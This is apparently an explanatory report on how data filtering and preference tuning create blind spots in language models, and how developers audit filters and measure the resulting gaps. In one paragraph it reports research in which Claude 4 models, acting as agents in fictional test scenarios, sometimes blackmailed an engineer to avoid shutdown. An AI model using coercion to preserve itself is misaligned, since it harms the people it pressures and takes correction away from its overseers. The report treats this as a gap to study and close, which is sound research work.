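# Blind spots left by training data selection and preference tuning, and how developers measure them

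## What a blind spot is and how training can leave one

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers turn language models into chat assistants and coding agents by training them in stages, and they choose what the model learns from at each stage. A blind spot is a region of inputs where the finished model does much worse than its average, and its developers neither intended this nor knew about it. The region can be a language, a dialect, a school subject, a group of users or a task format. A blind spot can arise without any error, because a choice that raises the model's average score can also reduce the amount of text it needed to do well in one small region.

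### The stages of training

Developers rarely release their training data, so the fullest accounts come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Blind spots can begin with how the training text is collected. Most of the Olmo 3 text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, in 104 snapshots ending on December 31, 2024. Common Crawl starts from a seed set of sites and tries to cover as much of the web as it can, but *Data, Data, and Data*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Held, points out that a growing number of sites now disallow crawling. For academic papers, the Olmo team ran its own crawler, which obeyed those restrictions and stopped at paywalls. Even before filtering, the text therefore has little or no coverage of events after 2024, closed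 sites, paywalled literature and anything people seldom write down online.

The next step is filtering, which the Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length and pages full of symbols or repetition, and a language classifier kept only pages with English text, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut this to 9.7 billion, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents. Much of this loss is harmless, since exact copies alone made up 67% of what the rules had let through, but some of it affects certain kinds of text more than others. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats these filtering choices as a source of selection bias, because toxicity filters may remove dialect text more often than other text,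 English-centred filters may shift the balance of topics, and deduplication may change how often a fact appears.

Developers also decide how often the model sees each kind of text they keep. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and chose the mixture with the best predicted scores on a set of benchmarks. That mixture gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software. In a trial with a larger model, the average score improved, but scores on 13 of 54 tasks fell slightly. Subjects that none of the benchmarks covered had no direct influence on which mixture was chosen.

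During pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of this mix. The result is called the base model. Many recipes now add a shorter stage called mid-training. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports pretraining its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then training it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data: long documents, reasoning, code, instructions, and records of the model acting as an agent (using tools to carry out a task). Other kinds of text are rarer in this later stage than in pretraining.

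Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.25 million such examples. Mathematics and science made up 42% of them, coding 30%, and the multilingual set 4.3% (97,156 examples). In a small experiment by the same team, a model tuned on 100,000 reasoning examples scored 35.7 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. Adding a single category of data, up to 100,000 examples of precise instructions, raised the score to 70.4. None of the nine benchmarks in that experiment was devoted to languages other than English, so the team could have missed a comparable weakness in Portuguese or Hindi.

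Preference tuning takes two answers to the same prompt and trains the model to be more likely to produce the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict human raters' choices by giving each answer a single score, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Preference pairs can also be built without human raters. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer always came from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. Of the 200,000 prompts in that set, 4,078 (about 2%) were multilingual. Preference data can thus include few prompts of a given kind. It can also lack useful differences between answers, because if both share a fault, training on the pair does not teach the model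 to avoid it.

Current pipelines combine preference tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with eight stages of tuning, puts RLHF last, to shape the qualities of open-ended answers that no program can verify. Its fine-tuning stage took every prompt and answer from 17 public datasets, without new human annotation, so any gap those datasets share would carry over to the model.

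### Three kinds of gap

Losses at different stages produce different failures, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest kind of blind spot is missing knowledge. A model cannot recall a fact that was absent from its training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that adjusting the model cannot help unless the new training data contain the fact, and that otherwise the fact has to come from outside the model, for instance from a retrieved document. They add that the model often gives a fluent wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, so users may not report the problem.

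A model can also have a skill that works only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in 136 families of four. The models could solve nearly everything if they had several tries, but they were inconsistent across repeated tries and small changes in the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all are right is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.8 and four tries, the first figure is 99.8% and the second is 41%, so a developer who reports only the first will miss the inconsistency.

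Repeated sampling helps distinguish an unreliable skill from missing knowledge. A base model that succeeds on one try in twenty will produce at least one right answer in 64 tries about 96% of the time, whereas a model that lacks a fact will usually keep failing. Multiple-choice questions don't suit this test, because the model can guess the right answer. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sets out one prominent view, that reinforcement learning mainly turns a base model's rare successes into reliable ones. If that is right, reinforcement learning can do little where the base model never succeeds, and the developer has to change the training data.

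A third kind of gap appears when a behaviour taught in one setting does not carry over to another. In the best-documented case, models from Anthropic's Claude 4 family acted as agents in fictional test scenarios and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the training in good conduct had rewarded the wrong thing, some other part of training had affected the behaviour, or the training in good conduct had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the training in good conduct was chat without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat.

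Kutasov and colleagues report two results that bear directly on coverage. Adding tool definitions to the training conversations substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Giving the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude made the behaviour more frequent. They suggest that where such training is thin, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, in this case from stories about AIs that behave badly. This mechanism is still a hypothesis, but the effect of the tool definitions makes it hard to doubt that there is a gap in coverage.

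Milder cases are probably common. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the K2 Team trained separate experts in five domains and merged them. When the team evaluated the merged model, they found weaknesses with unfamiliar agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), so they added a final round of fine-tuning to address those weaknesses.

Capabilities that developers remove on purpose are not blind spots. The Olmo team blocked adult sites, removed documents with sensitive personal data, and cut requests for images from the tuning prompts because the model cannot draw. The resulting poor performance is deliberate, as is most of the weakness in other languages that comes from an English-only filter. But the side effects of such decisions can be blind spots. Ettinger and colleagues found that a filter for personal data has to consider the type of document, because a conference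 paper lists its authors and their employers, just as a bank statement might list a customer and their employer. A cruder filter would have removed research papers along with bank statements, and the resulting gap in scientific knowledge would have been a blind spot.

### Out-of-distribution, relative to a stage

The training distribution is the mix of texts, prompts and situations a model was trained on, with their relative frequencies. An input is out-of-distribution when it is rare in that mix or absent from it. Classical machine learning had one training set, but a language model has a different mix at every stage. Wang and colleagues therefore define an input *x* as out-of-distribution for stage *k* if its probability under that stage's data falls below a threshold τ_*k*. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered such text well, while supervised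 fine-tuning hardly covered it. The model can then write the programming language but still mishandles the request, and adding more code to the pretraining mix would be the wrong fix. By the same reasoning, a dialect can be common in web text but missing from the preference data.

The choice of tuning data can affect a model's performance even when pretraining stays the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested this by tuning 81 copies of three base models on real English-language prompts, with each copy's prompts drawn from a particular period, user group or place. The study then compared each copy with another copy of the same base model that had been tuned on prompts from the population used in the test. A separate language model judged the answers. The copies tuned on other prompts lost 73% of these comparisons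 on average, and 88% when the two populations were different user groups. Pretraining cannot explain the difference, because both copies shared it. These percentages count a slightly worse answer the same as a useless one, so they do not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The models were also fairly small, at 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The definition is harder to apply to pretraining, because outsiders often have no sample of the data and the corpora are so large that almost anything may occur in them somewhere. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem with a toy model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then tested on stories with errors added. Nobody can be that sure what is missing from a full-sized model's training data, so it is usually safer to call something "rare" than "absent".

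### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. Its training data included plenty of text like 950 of them, and it answers 94% of those correctly (893). The other 50 are of an unfamiliar kind, and it answers 40% of those correctly (20). Its overall score is 91.3% (913 out of 1,000), which gives no sign of the low score on the unfamiliar questions.

The 50 questions form a slice, which is a subset of inputs that share a property and that the developer scores separately. If the slice makes up a share *s* of the test, the overall score is (1 − *s*) × 94% + *s* × 40%. At *s* = 0.05, raising the slice's score to 94% would raise the overall score by only 2.7 points. A fall in the slice's score from 40% to 20% would lower the overall score by one point, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.7 points either way on a test of this size. But for users who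 draw 60% of their questions from the unfamiliar region, the same model is right about 62% of the time.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) had earlier shown that large subsets of cases can dominate an overall score and conceal poor results on small ones, with differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Scoring each subset separately can expose these gaps, but someone has to think of the subset first, and scores on small subsets are imprecise. A score of 40% on 50 questions has an uncertainty of about 14 points in each direction, which is small enough to establish a gap against 94% but too large to tell two moderately good repairs apart.

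A held-out test, whose items the developer keeps out of training and out of every development decision, shows whether a good score reflects more than repeated tuning towards familiar benchmarks. The Olmo team reserved four benchmarks in this way while building its base model, each matched to a broad ability that pretraining already targeted. Such a set can expose overfitting, but it is much less likely to expose a region that nobody targeted, because the same judgement about what matters shaped both the training mix and the test.

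Developers can search for blind spots in the order of training. They first check what the filters removed and whether the model lost an ability as a result, then what the preference data and the reward model favour, and then how the tuned model differs from the base model. Next, they test the model on kinds of data that training didn't cover, search for failures that nobody listed in advance, and measure the model's confidence, because these methods can reveal a gap whatever its origin. Finally, they repair the gaps they found and run a new check to see whether the repair worked.

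## Checking what the data filters removed

Filters remove most web text before pretraining begins, so they are the natural place to start looking for gaps. Each filter is a rule or a classifier that decides whether to keep a document, or sometimes a single line. Developers can rerun a filter on a sample of raw text and count what it drops from each language, group or subject, which takes far less computation than training a model. These counts can show that text was removed, but developers need a separate test to find out whether the model lost an ability as a result.

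Developers have good reasons to filter. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, criticise one widely copied filter but accept that much of the web is repeated boilerplate, markup code, pornography and hate speech. Training on junk also costs money, because the computing needed grows with the number of tokens. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a public corpus built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 1.4 trillion tokens of English text before cleaning and 156 billion afterwards, so one pass over the cleaned corpus takes about a ninth of the computing. An audit has to establish whether a filter removes much more from some groups or subjects than from others, and whether the text it removes is junk.

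### What each type of filter tends to drop

Word blocklists are the simplest type of filter. C4's developers removed every document that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms, whatever the context, so the filter could remove a sex education page as well as a pornographic one. Long documents are more likely to be removed because one match is enough. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the average removed document was more than three times as long as the average document kept.

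The choice of list matters too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two lists over a sample of Common Crawl. The list of sexual terms mostly matched words from pornography, while the five most frequent matches for a list of racist and misogynist terms included the phrase "married to". Some developers accept false matches. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword list that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and was meant to catch most mentions of AI systems and nearly all text that portrays AI negatively. The researchers wanted to miss as little as possible for an experiment, and they warn that the method is probably unsuitable for production models.

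A language filter estimates the probability that a document is in a given language, such as English, and drops the document if the probability is below a cut-off. C4 required 0.99, while other pipelines have used 0.5 or 0.65. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 10.3 million websites whose "about" pages often gave the owner's occupation or location. One common language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but full of local names, and the identifier misclassified them as another language. Others had the same text in two languages, and the filter scored the page as a whole. All the pages in the study had already passed a looser English filter, so English pages that failed it are missing from the count.

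Rules on length and repetition test only the form of a text. C4's filters dropped lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and then documents with fewer than five sentences. The rules written for Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, also check for repeated phrases, symbols and common English words. When Lucy and colleagues applied the Gopher rules, the rules removed 47% of pages from websites about women's fashion and 19% of pages from legal websites. Many of the pages in heavily filtered topics listed products or had probably relied on pictures. C4's punctuation rule may also remove poems and song lyrics, since their lines often end without a full stop.

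A toxicity classifier is trained on examples that people labelled as abusive or acceptable, and it scores new text. Different classifiers flag very different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested three that developers had used on real corpora. On the same sample, the classifiers flagged 459, 2,155 and 2,649 sentences. The second most active classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the most active one did. An audit of one toxicity filter is therefore weak evidence about another.

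Quality classifiers compare each document with reference text that the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the filter was a logistic regression trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. The score measures only how closely a document resembles the reference text, so documents on subjects that are rare there tend to score low. When Lucy and colleagues built a similar classifier and removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, they lost 33% of the pages by home inspectors. The top-scoring 10% included 38% of the pages by news correspondents.

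A high quality score also doesn't guarantee that text is harmless. A quality classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged.

### How to audit a filter

The auditor first draws a random sample of the unfiltered documents. A sample taken midway through the pipeline would omit the documents that earlier steps removed, and language identification is usually one of those steps.

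Next, the auditor labels each document by group or topic. For text *by* a group, the label can come from what authors say about themselves, a publication's location or a dialect classifier. For text *about* a group, the auditor can search for names and identity terms. Results for the two can differ because a news report about a community is usually written in a different style from the community's own posts. Automatic labels also contain errors, so a person has to check a sample by hand.

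The auditor then runs the filter and calculates each group's retention rate, the share of its documents that the filter keeps. Suppose the filter keeps 6,000 of 10,000 documents from group A and 150 of 500 from group B. The retention rates are 60% and 30%, so the retention ratio of B to A is 0.5. Group B made up 4.8% of the sample before filtering (500 of 10,500) and makes up 2.4% afterwards (150 of 6,150). In general, if a group starts with a share *s* and its retention ratio to the rest of the sample is *r*, its share after filtering is *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*). For a small group, this is close to *r* times the original share.

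With only 500 documents from group B, the ratio is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.57 is narrow enough to establish a large loss. If the auditor had found only 20 documents from group B and the filter had kept six, the same ratio would be much weaker evidence. For rare groups, it helps to collect extra documents and use the original random sample to estimate each group's share.

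Comparing retention rates is better than comparing removal rates, because a filter that removes very little can produce an alarming ratio of removals. In the sample that Stranisci and Hardmeier used, a list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Women's mentions were 1.8 times as likely to be removed, but their retention rate was 0.98 times men's, so their share of the corpus barely changed. A quality classifier trained on pages popular on Reddit had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. It kept 66.9% of mentions of Western women and 55.4% of mentions of Western men, so men's retention rate was 0.83 times women's.

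The auditor should repeat the calculation within topics, because small overall losses can still fall heavily on one topic. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. Losses also compound across filters. If three successive filters each have a retention ratio of 0.8 for a small group, measured on the documents that reach them, the group ends up with about half its original share (0.8³ = 0.51).

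Finally, people read a sample of the removed documents and say which ones they would have kept. A low retention ratio may mean that a group's pages contained more spam, and the only way to find out is to read them. The readers should also see some documents that the filter kept, without knowing which are which, so that the auditor can tell whether the readers disagree with this filter in particular or would keep nearly everything.

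### What audits of C4 and GPT-3's filter found

Dodge and colleagues made auditing C4 much easier by publishing three versions of it: the English text before cleaning, the text after every filter except the blocklist, and the final corpus. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the blocklist. C4's developers intended the blocklist to remove obscene material, but Dodge and colleagues found that it also disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

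In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used these versions to study African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. A dialect classifier labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language before the blocklist was applied and 280,604 afterwards, a retention rate of 63%. The rate for all documents was 92%, so the ratio of the two rates is about 0.68. The blocklist removed many texts that native speakers considered inappropriate, so part of the loss was intended.

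Deas and colleagues studied 12 open corpora. African American Language made up between 0.007% and about 0.18% of documents in 11 of them, and a smaller share in the other, which consisted of educational text. They also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to keep the mainstream texts. Length may explain part of the difference, because the mainstream texts were about 50% longer on average, and Lucy and colleagues had found that nearly all classifiers give longer pages higher scores.

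Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample of this study's labels and found identifiable features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50–60% likely to be African American Language, and in only 23% of those rated at least 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of rap artists. The true amount of African American Language is therefore probably even smaller than the counts suggest, and the ratio of 0.68 describes a mixture of dialect and other text. The annotators also thought that 51% of the texts with dialect features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Keeping more of these documents would raise the count without giving the model much natural speech to learn from.

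To study GPT-3's quality filter, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they linked to census data. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

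Subject matter had a bigger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, after adjusting for length and style. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. The distribution of scores was much the same for news outlets that fact-checkers rated high and low for reliability. Because these are scores rather than retention rates, they show which kinds of writing the filter favored but not how many school newspapers were left out of GPT-3's training data. For finding blind spots, the results on subject and style are probably more useful than those on wealth, because they point to kinds of writing that can be tested directly, such as personal accounts and local announcements.

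### Flag rates in the 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. The researchers searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, which had already passed language identification and length rules, for sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin.

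Two of the filters were word lists: Hatebase, a list of slurs, and the Shutterstock list of sexual terms that C4 had used. The other two were classifiers. One came from the recipe for Dolma, an open corpus, and the other was HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and MD-Judge from academic researchers. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

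| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock list | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma classifier | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. These results do not fully support Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often.

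Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The percentages therefore don't show what share of all such sentences a filter would remove, or which group loses more text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them because of the Shutterstock list, and 200 about the second, 97 of them because of that list. The list accounts for a larger share of the first group's flagged sentences (77% against 48.5%), but it removes a smaller share of all the sentences about that group (7.7% against 9.7%).

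The published figures do not quite fit this description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. Whatever the explanation, the table is better evidence of which filters flag mentions of which groups than of how much text filtering removes from a corpus. An auditor who wanted retention ratios would need to divide by the total number of sentences that mention each group, including those that no filter flagged.

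Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, the Shutterstock list of sexual terms flagged 99.3%, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. The other three filters flagged between 0.2% and 8.1%. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how much of all text about Central America C4's blocklist would remove.

Stranisci and colleagues do not give the number of Central American sentences, only a minimum of 50 for each region they analysed. A rate of 0.2% requires at least about 400 sentences, so the sample was probably not tiny. They also give no examples of the wording. The list of sexual terms could have matched so many sentences because many were copies of similar adult advertisements, in which case the 400 sentences would amount to far fewer independent ones. Reading a few dozen would be enough to check.

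The human part of the audit covered 500 sentences. Two linguistics students each said whether they would remove the text, and could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints (54). In one case, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart. If a filter regularly drops nontoxic text like this, the model could end up with a gap in medical knowledge.

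These percentages do not estimate the filters' error rate on the whole web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are harder to judge than usual. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also judged single sentences, while filters like C4's blocklist remove whole documents. Still, the choice of sentences alone can't easily explain a figure near 90%, which suggests that human reviewers would disagree with many of the removals.

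### What outsiders can check when the corpus is secret

Most of these audits relied on public text and published filters. Many developers release neither, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of any filter for harmful pretraining text in the technical reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

An outsider can rebuild a filter from its description, as Gururangan and colleagues did. Their version told reference text from random web pages with 91.7% accuracy, but they had to use a public collection of books because OpenAI had not identified its own. A rebuilt filter shows what the method tends to drop, though the developer's own filter may have dropped different text. Someone who holds a special collection, such as an archive of regional newspapers, can also run it through several published filters. If most of them reject the collection, that is a reason to test models with undisclosed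 filters on the same material.

Documentation can narrow the search, but it usually omits the details an auditor needs most. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation for 41 language model releases against 24 pretraining disclosure requirements. Thirty-seven releases met the requirement on data size, but only two met the one on language mix and three met the one on subject mix. Of the 27 releases with public weights but little access to the data or code, ten met the requirement to describe their processing methods.

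Newer releases were not generally better documented. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the disclosure score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Llama 1, for instance, came with a list of named data sources and their proportions, while the reports for later Llama models gave only broader descriptions. The sample excluded models without public weights and favoured those with a technical report, so disclosure across the industry is probably worse. However, a release could fail a requirement despite publishing useful partial information. All 14 fully open releases in the sample provided training code and enough information to replicate the data, so outsiders could measure the language mix even where the developer had not reported it.

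In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models must now by law publish a summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the rule took effect on August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office is due to start enforcing it a year later. Models on the market before the rule took effect have until August 2, 2027. An extensive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer.

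The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The template covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, which can help an outsider spot a source that is missing altogether. Its section on processing is about copyright restrictions and the removal of illegal content, so a developer could complete the template without saying how many documents its quality filter rejected, or from whom. To calculate a retention ratio, an outsider would still need either the filter and a sample of the unfiltered text, or the developer's counts for each group before and after filtering.

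## Testing whether missing data became a missing ability

A filter can remove a document without the model losing anything, because other documents may teach the same thing. Sometimes very little text is enough. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words. To show that a filter caused a blind spot, a developer has to connect the missing text to a weakness in the finished model.

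### Three ways to make the connection

The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare them on the affected slice. Training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and few developers would repeat a run of that size to check one filter. They use small models instead, but the results may not hold for large ones. Filtering also shrinks the corpus, so the model trained on filtered text may have to repeat documents in training, and harm from the repetition can look like harm from the filter. Chance differences between training runs also matter when the slice is small.

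Developers can also measure the model's loss on text from the affected domain, which requires no exam questions and works on models too weak to pass an exam. The model assigns a probability *p* to each actual next token in the text, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. A loss of 3.37 means that the typical probability of the right token is e^−3.37, or about 1 in 29. Rathi and Radford got no useful signal from medical exams with models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters, but they could still compare the models' losses. The auditor has to compare two models on the same text, because some kinds of text are harder for any model to predict. A low loss can also come from a good command of style and vocabulary, so it doesn't prove that the model can answer questions on the subject.

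An auditor with access to the corpus can also count how often each fact, name or word appears in it and check whether accuracy rises with the count. This requires only one trained model, but searching trillions of tokens takes time and simple counts miss paraphrases. The main problem is that rare facts differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. A question about a rare disease may be harder than one about the common cold even if both appear equally often in the training data. The evidence is stronger if the auditor asks models trained on different corpora the same questions.

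### When unfiltered data wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained matched models to test whether filtering is necessary at all. They applied five filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token pool, which contains Common Crawl's text from before 2023.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English filter | Text that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
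| Repetition filter | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| Stop word filter | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the three filters above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text that also passes deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The researchers trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data for as long as that helped, and compared the lowest loss each dataset could reach with no limit on compute. With a 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered sample gave a higher loss than the first four filtered versions in the table. With 330 million parameters or more, it gave a lower loss than all five after enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

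Because the strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a large model, Mohri and colleagues ran a further test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample still gave better results. They also deliberately added junk documents with their words in random order. These eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount, eight times the size of the original sample. A model can learn something from shuffled text because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, for example, still puts "France" and "Paris" close together.

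A simple linear model in the same study suggests why model size matters. Suppose the training data mix *k* tasks with inputs that don't overlap, and the model can represent *r* independent patterns. If *r* is at least *k*, the model can learn every task, and the extra tasks do no harm. If *r* is smaller than *k*, the model must leave out some patterns. Its extra error is smallest when it leaves out the weakest ones, and that minimum is the sum of their strengths, σ_*j*². When the tasks' outputs are also unrelated, each σ_*j*² is a task's frequency multiplied by the size of its signal. So if the signals are equally strong, a model that is too small leaves out the rarest tasks first. By analogy, a small language model might still fail to learn a rare dialect after the developer removes the filter that used to drop it.

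To estimate what would happen with the whole pool, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For the one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over a two-billion-token sample, and ten over the largest. With an 80-million-parameter model and the largest sample, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb. They fitted two scaling laws to these crossing points, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other four passes over the data. Under both, unfiltered text from the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb near 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOPs).

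That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs at the time, 5 × 10^26. The figure is only a rough estimate because the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they tested. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the main constraint, as it is for most developers.

The study measured loss on the English part of C4, educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and machine-written texts from Cosmopedia. All three are curated English text, and the first two had already passed through filters. The results therefore show that discarded text can help a model predict the kind of text that filters keep, but not that unfiltered training gives better results in Yoruba or African American Language. An improvement there seems likely, since the English filter alone removed 72% of the sample, but the study did not measure it.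 Scoring the same models on the removed text would have taken little computing time compared with training them, which took most of the study's 20,000 or more hours on H200 chips.

### How a filter can raise scores and still leave a gap

Developers use quality classifiers because they improve benchmark scores. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) confirmed the improvement but found that it can hide losses. They built a quality classifier from each of five reference sets, kept the web documents that scored highest, and trained models with 350 million parameters on them. With four of the five sets, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science.

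By contrast, the loss on the reference text fell as the filter became stricter and then rose again, except when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. For two reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

The classifier's score depends on the ratio, *r*, of how common a type of document is in the reference set to how common it is on the web. An ideal classifier gives a score of *r* / (1 + *r*). Suppose one type makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, and another makes up 10% of both. The first has a ratio of 100 and scores 0.99, and the second has a ratio of 1 and scores 0.5. A strict filter keeps the first type and drops the second, although the second is ten times as common in the reference set.

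Nait Saada and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting one reference set into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. They argue that the bottom tenth is probably less valuable because it resembles the noisy web. That may be true of this set, but the same mechanism would affect any useful writing that is also common on the web.

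These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues. Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough filtered text to avoid repeating it in training, whereas Mohri and colleagues had little text and trained on it for as long as doing so helped. A strict filter is a better choice when text is plentiful and computing power is scarce.

Educational filters show a similar trade-off. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu was trained to predict the ratings, from 0 to 5, that a large language model gave web pages for educational value. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with 3.36 billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, C4 or DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did best on four tests of mostly scientific knowledge, but it did worse than the C4 model on HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA and SWAG, which test common sense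 about everyday events, objects and people.

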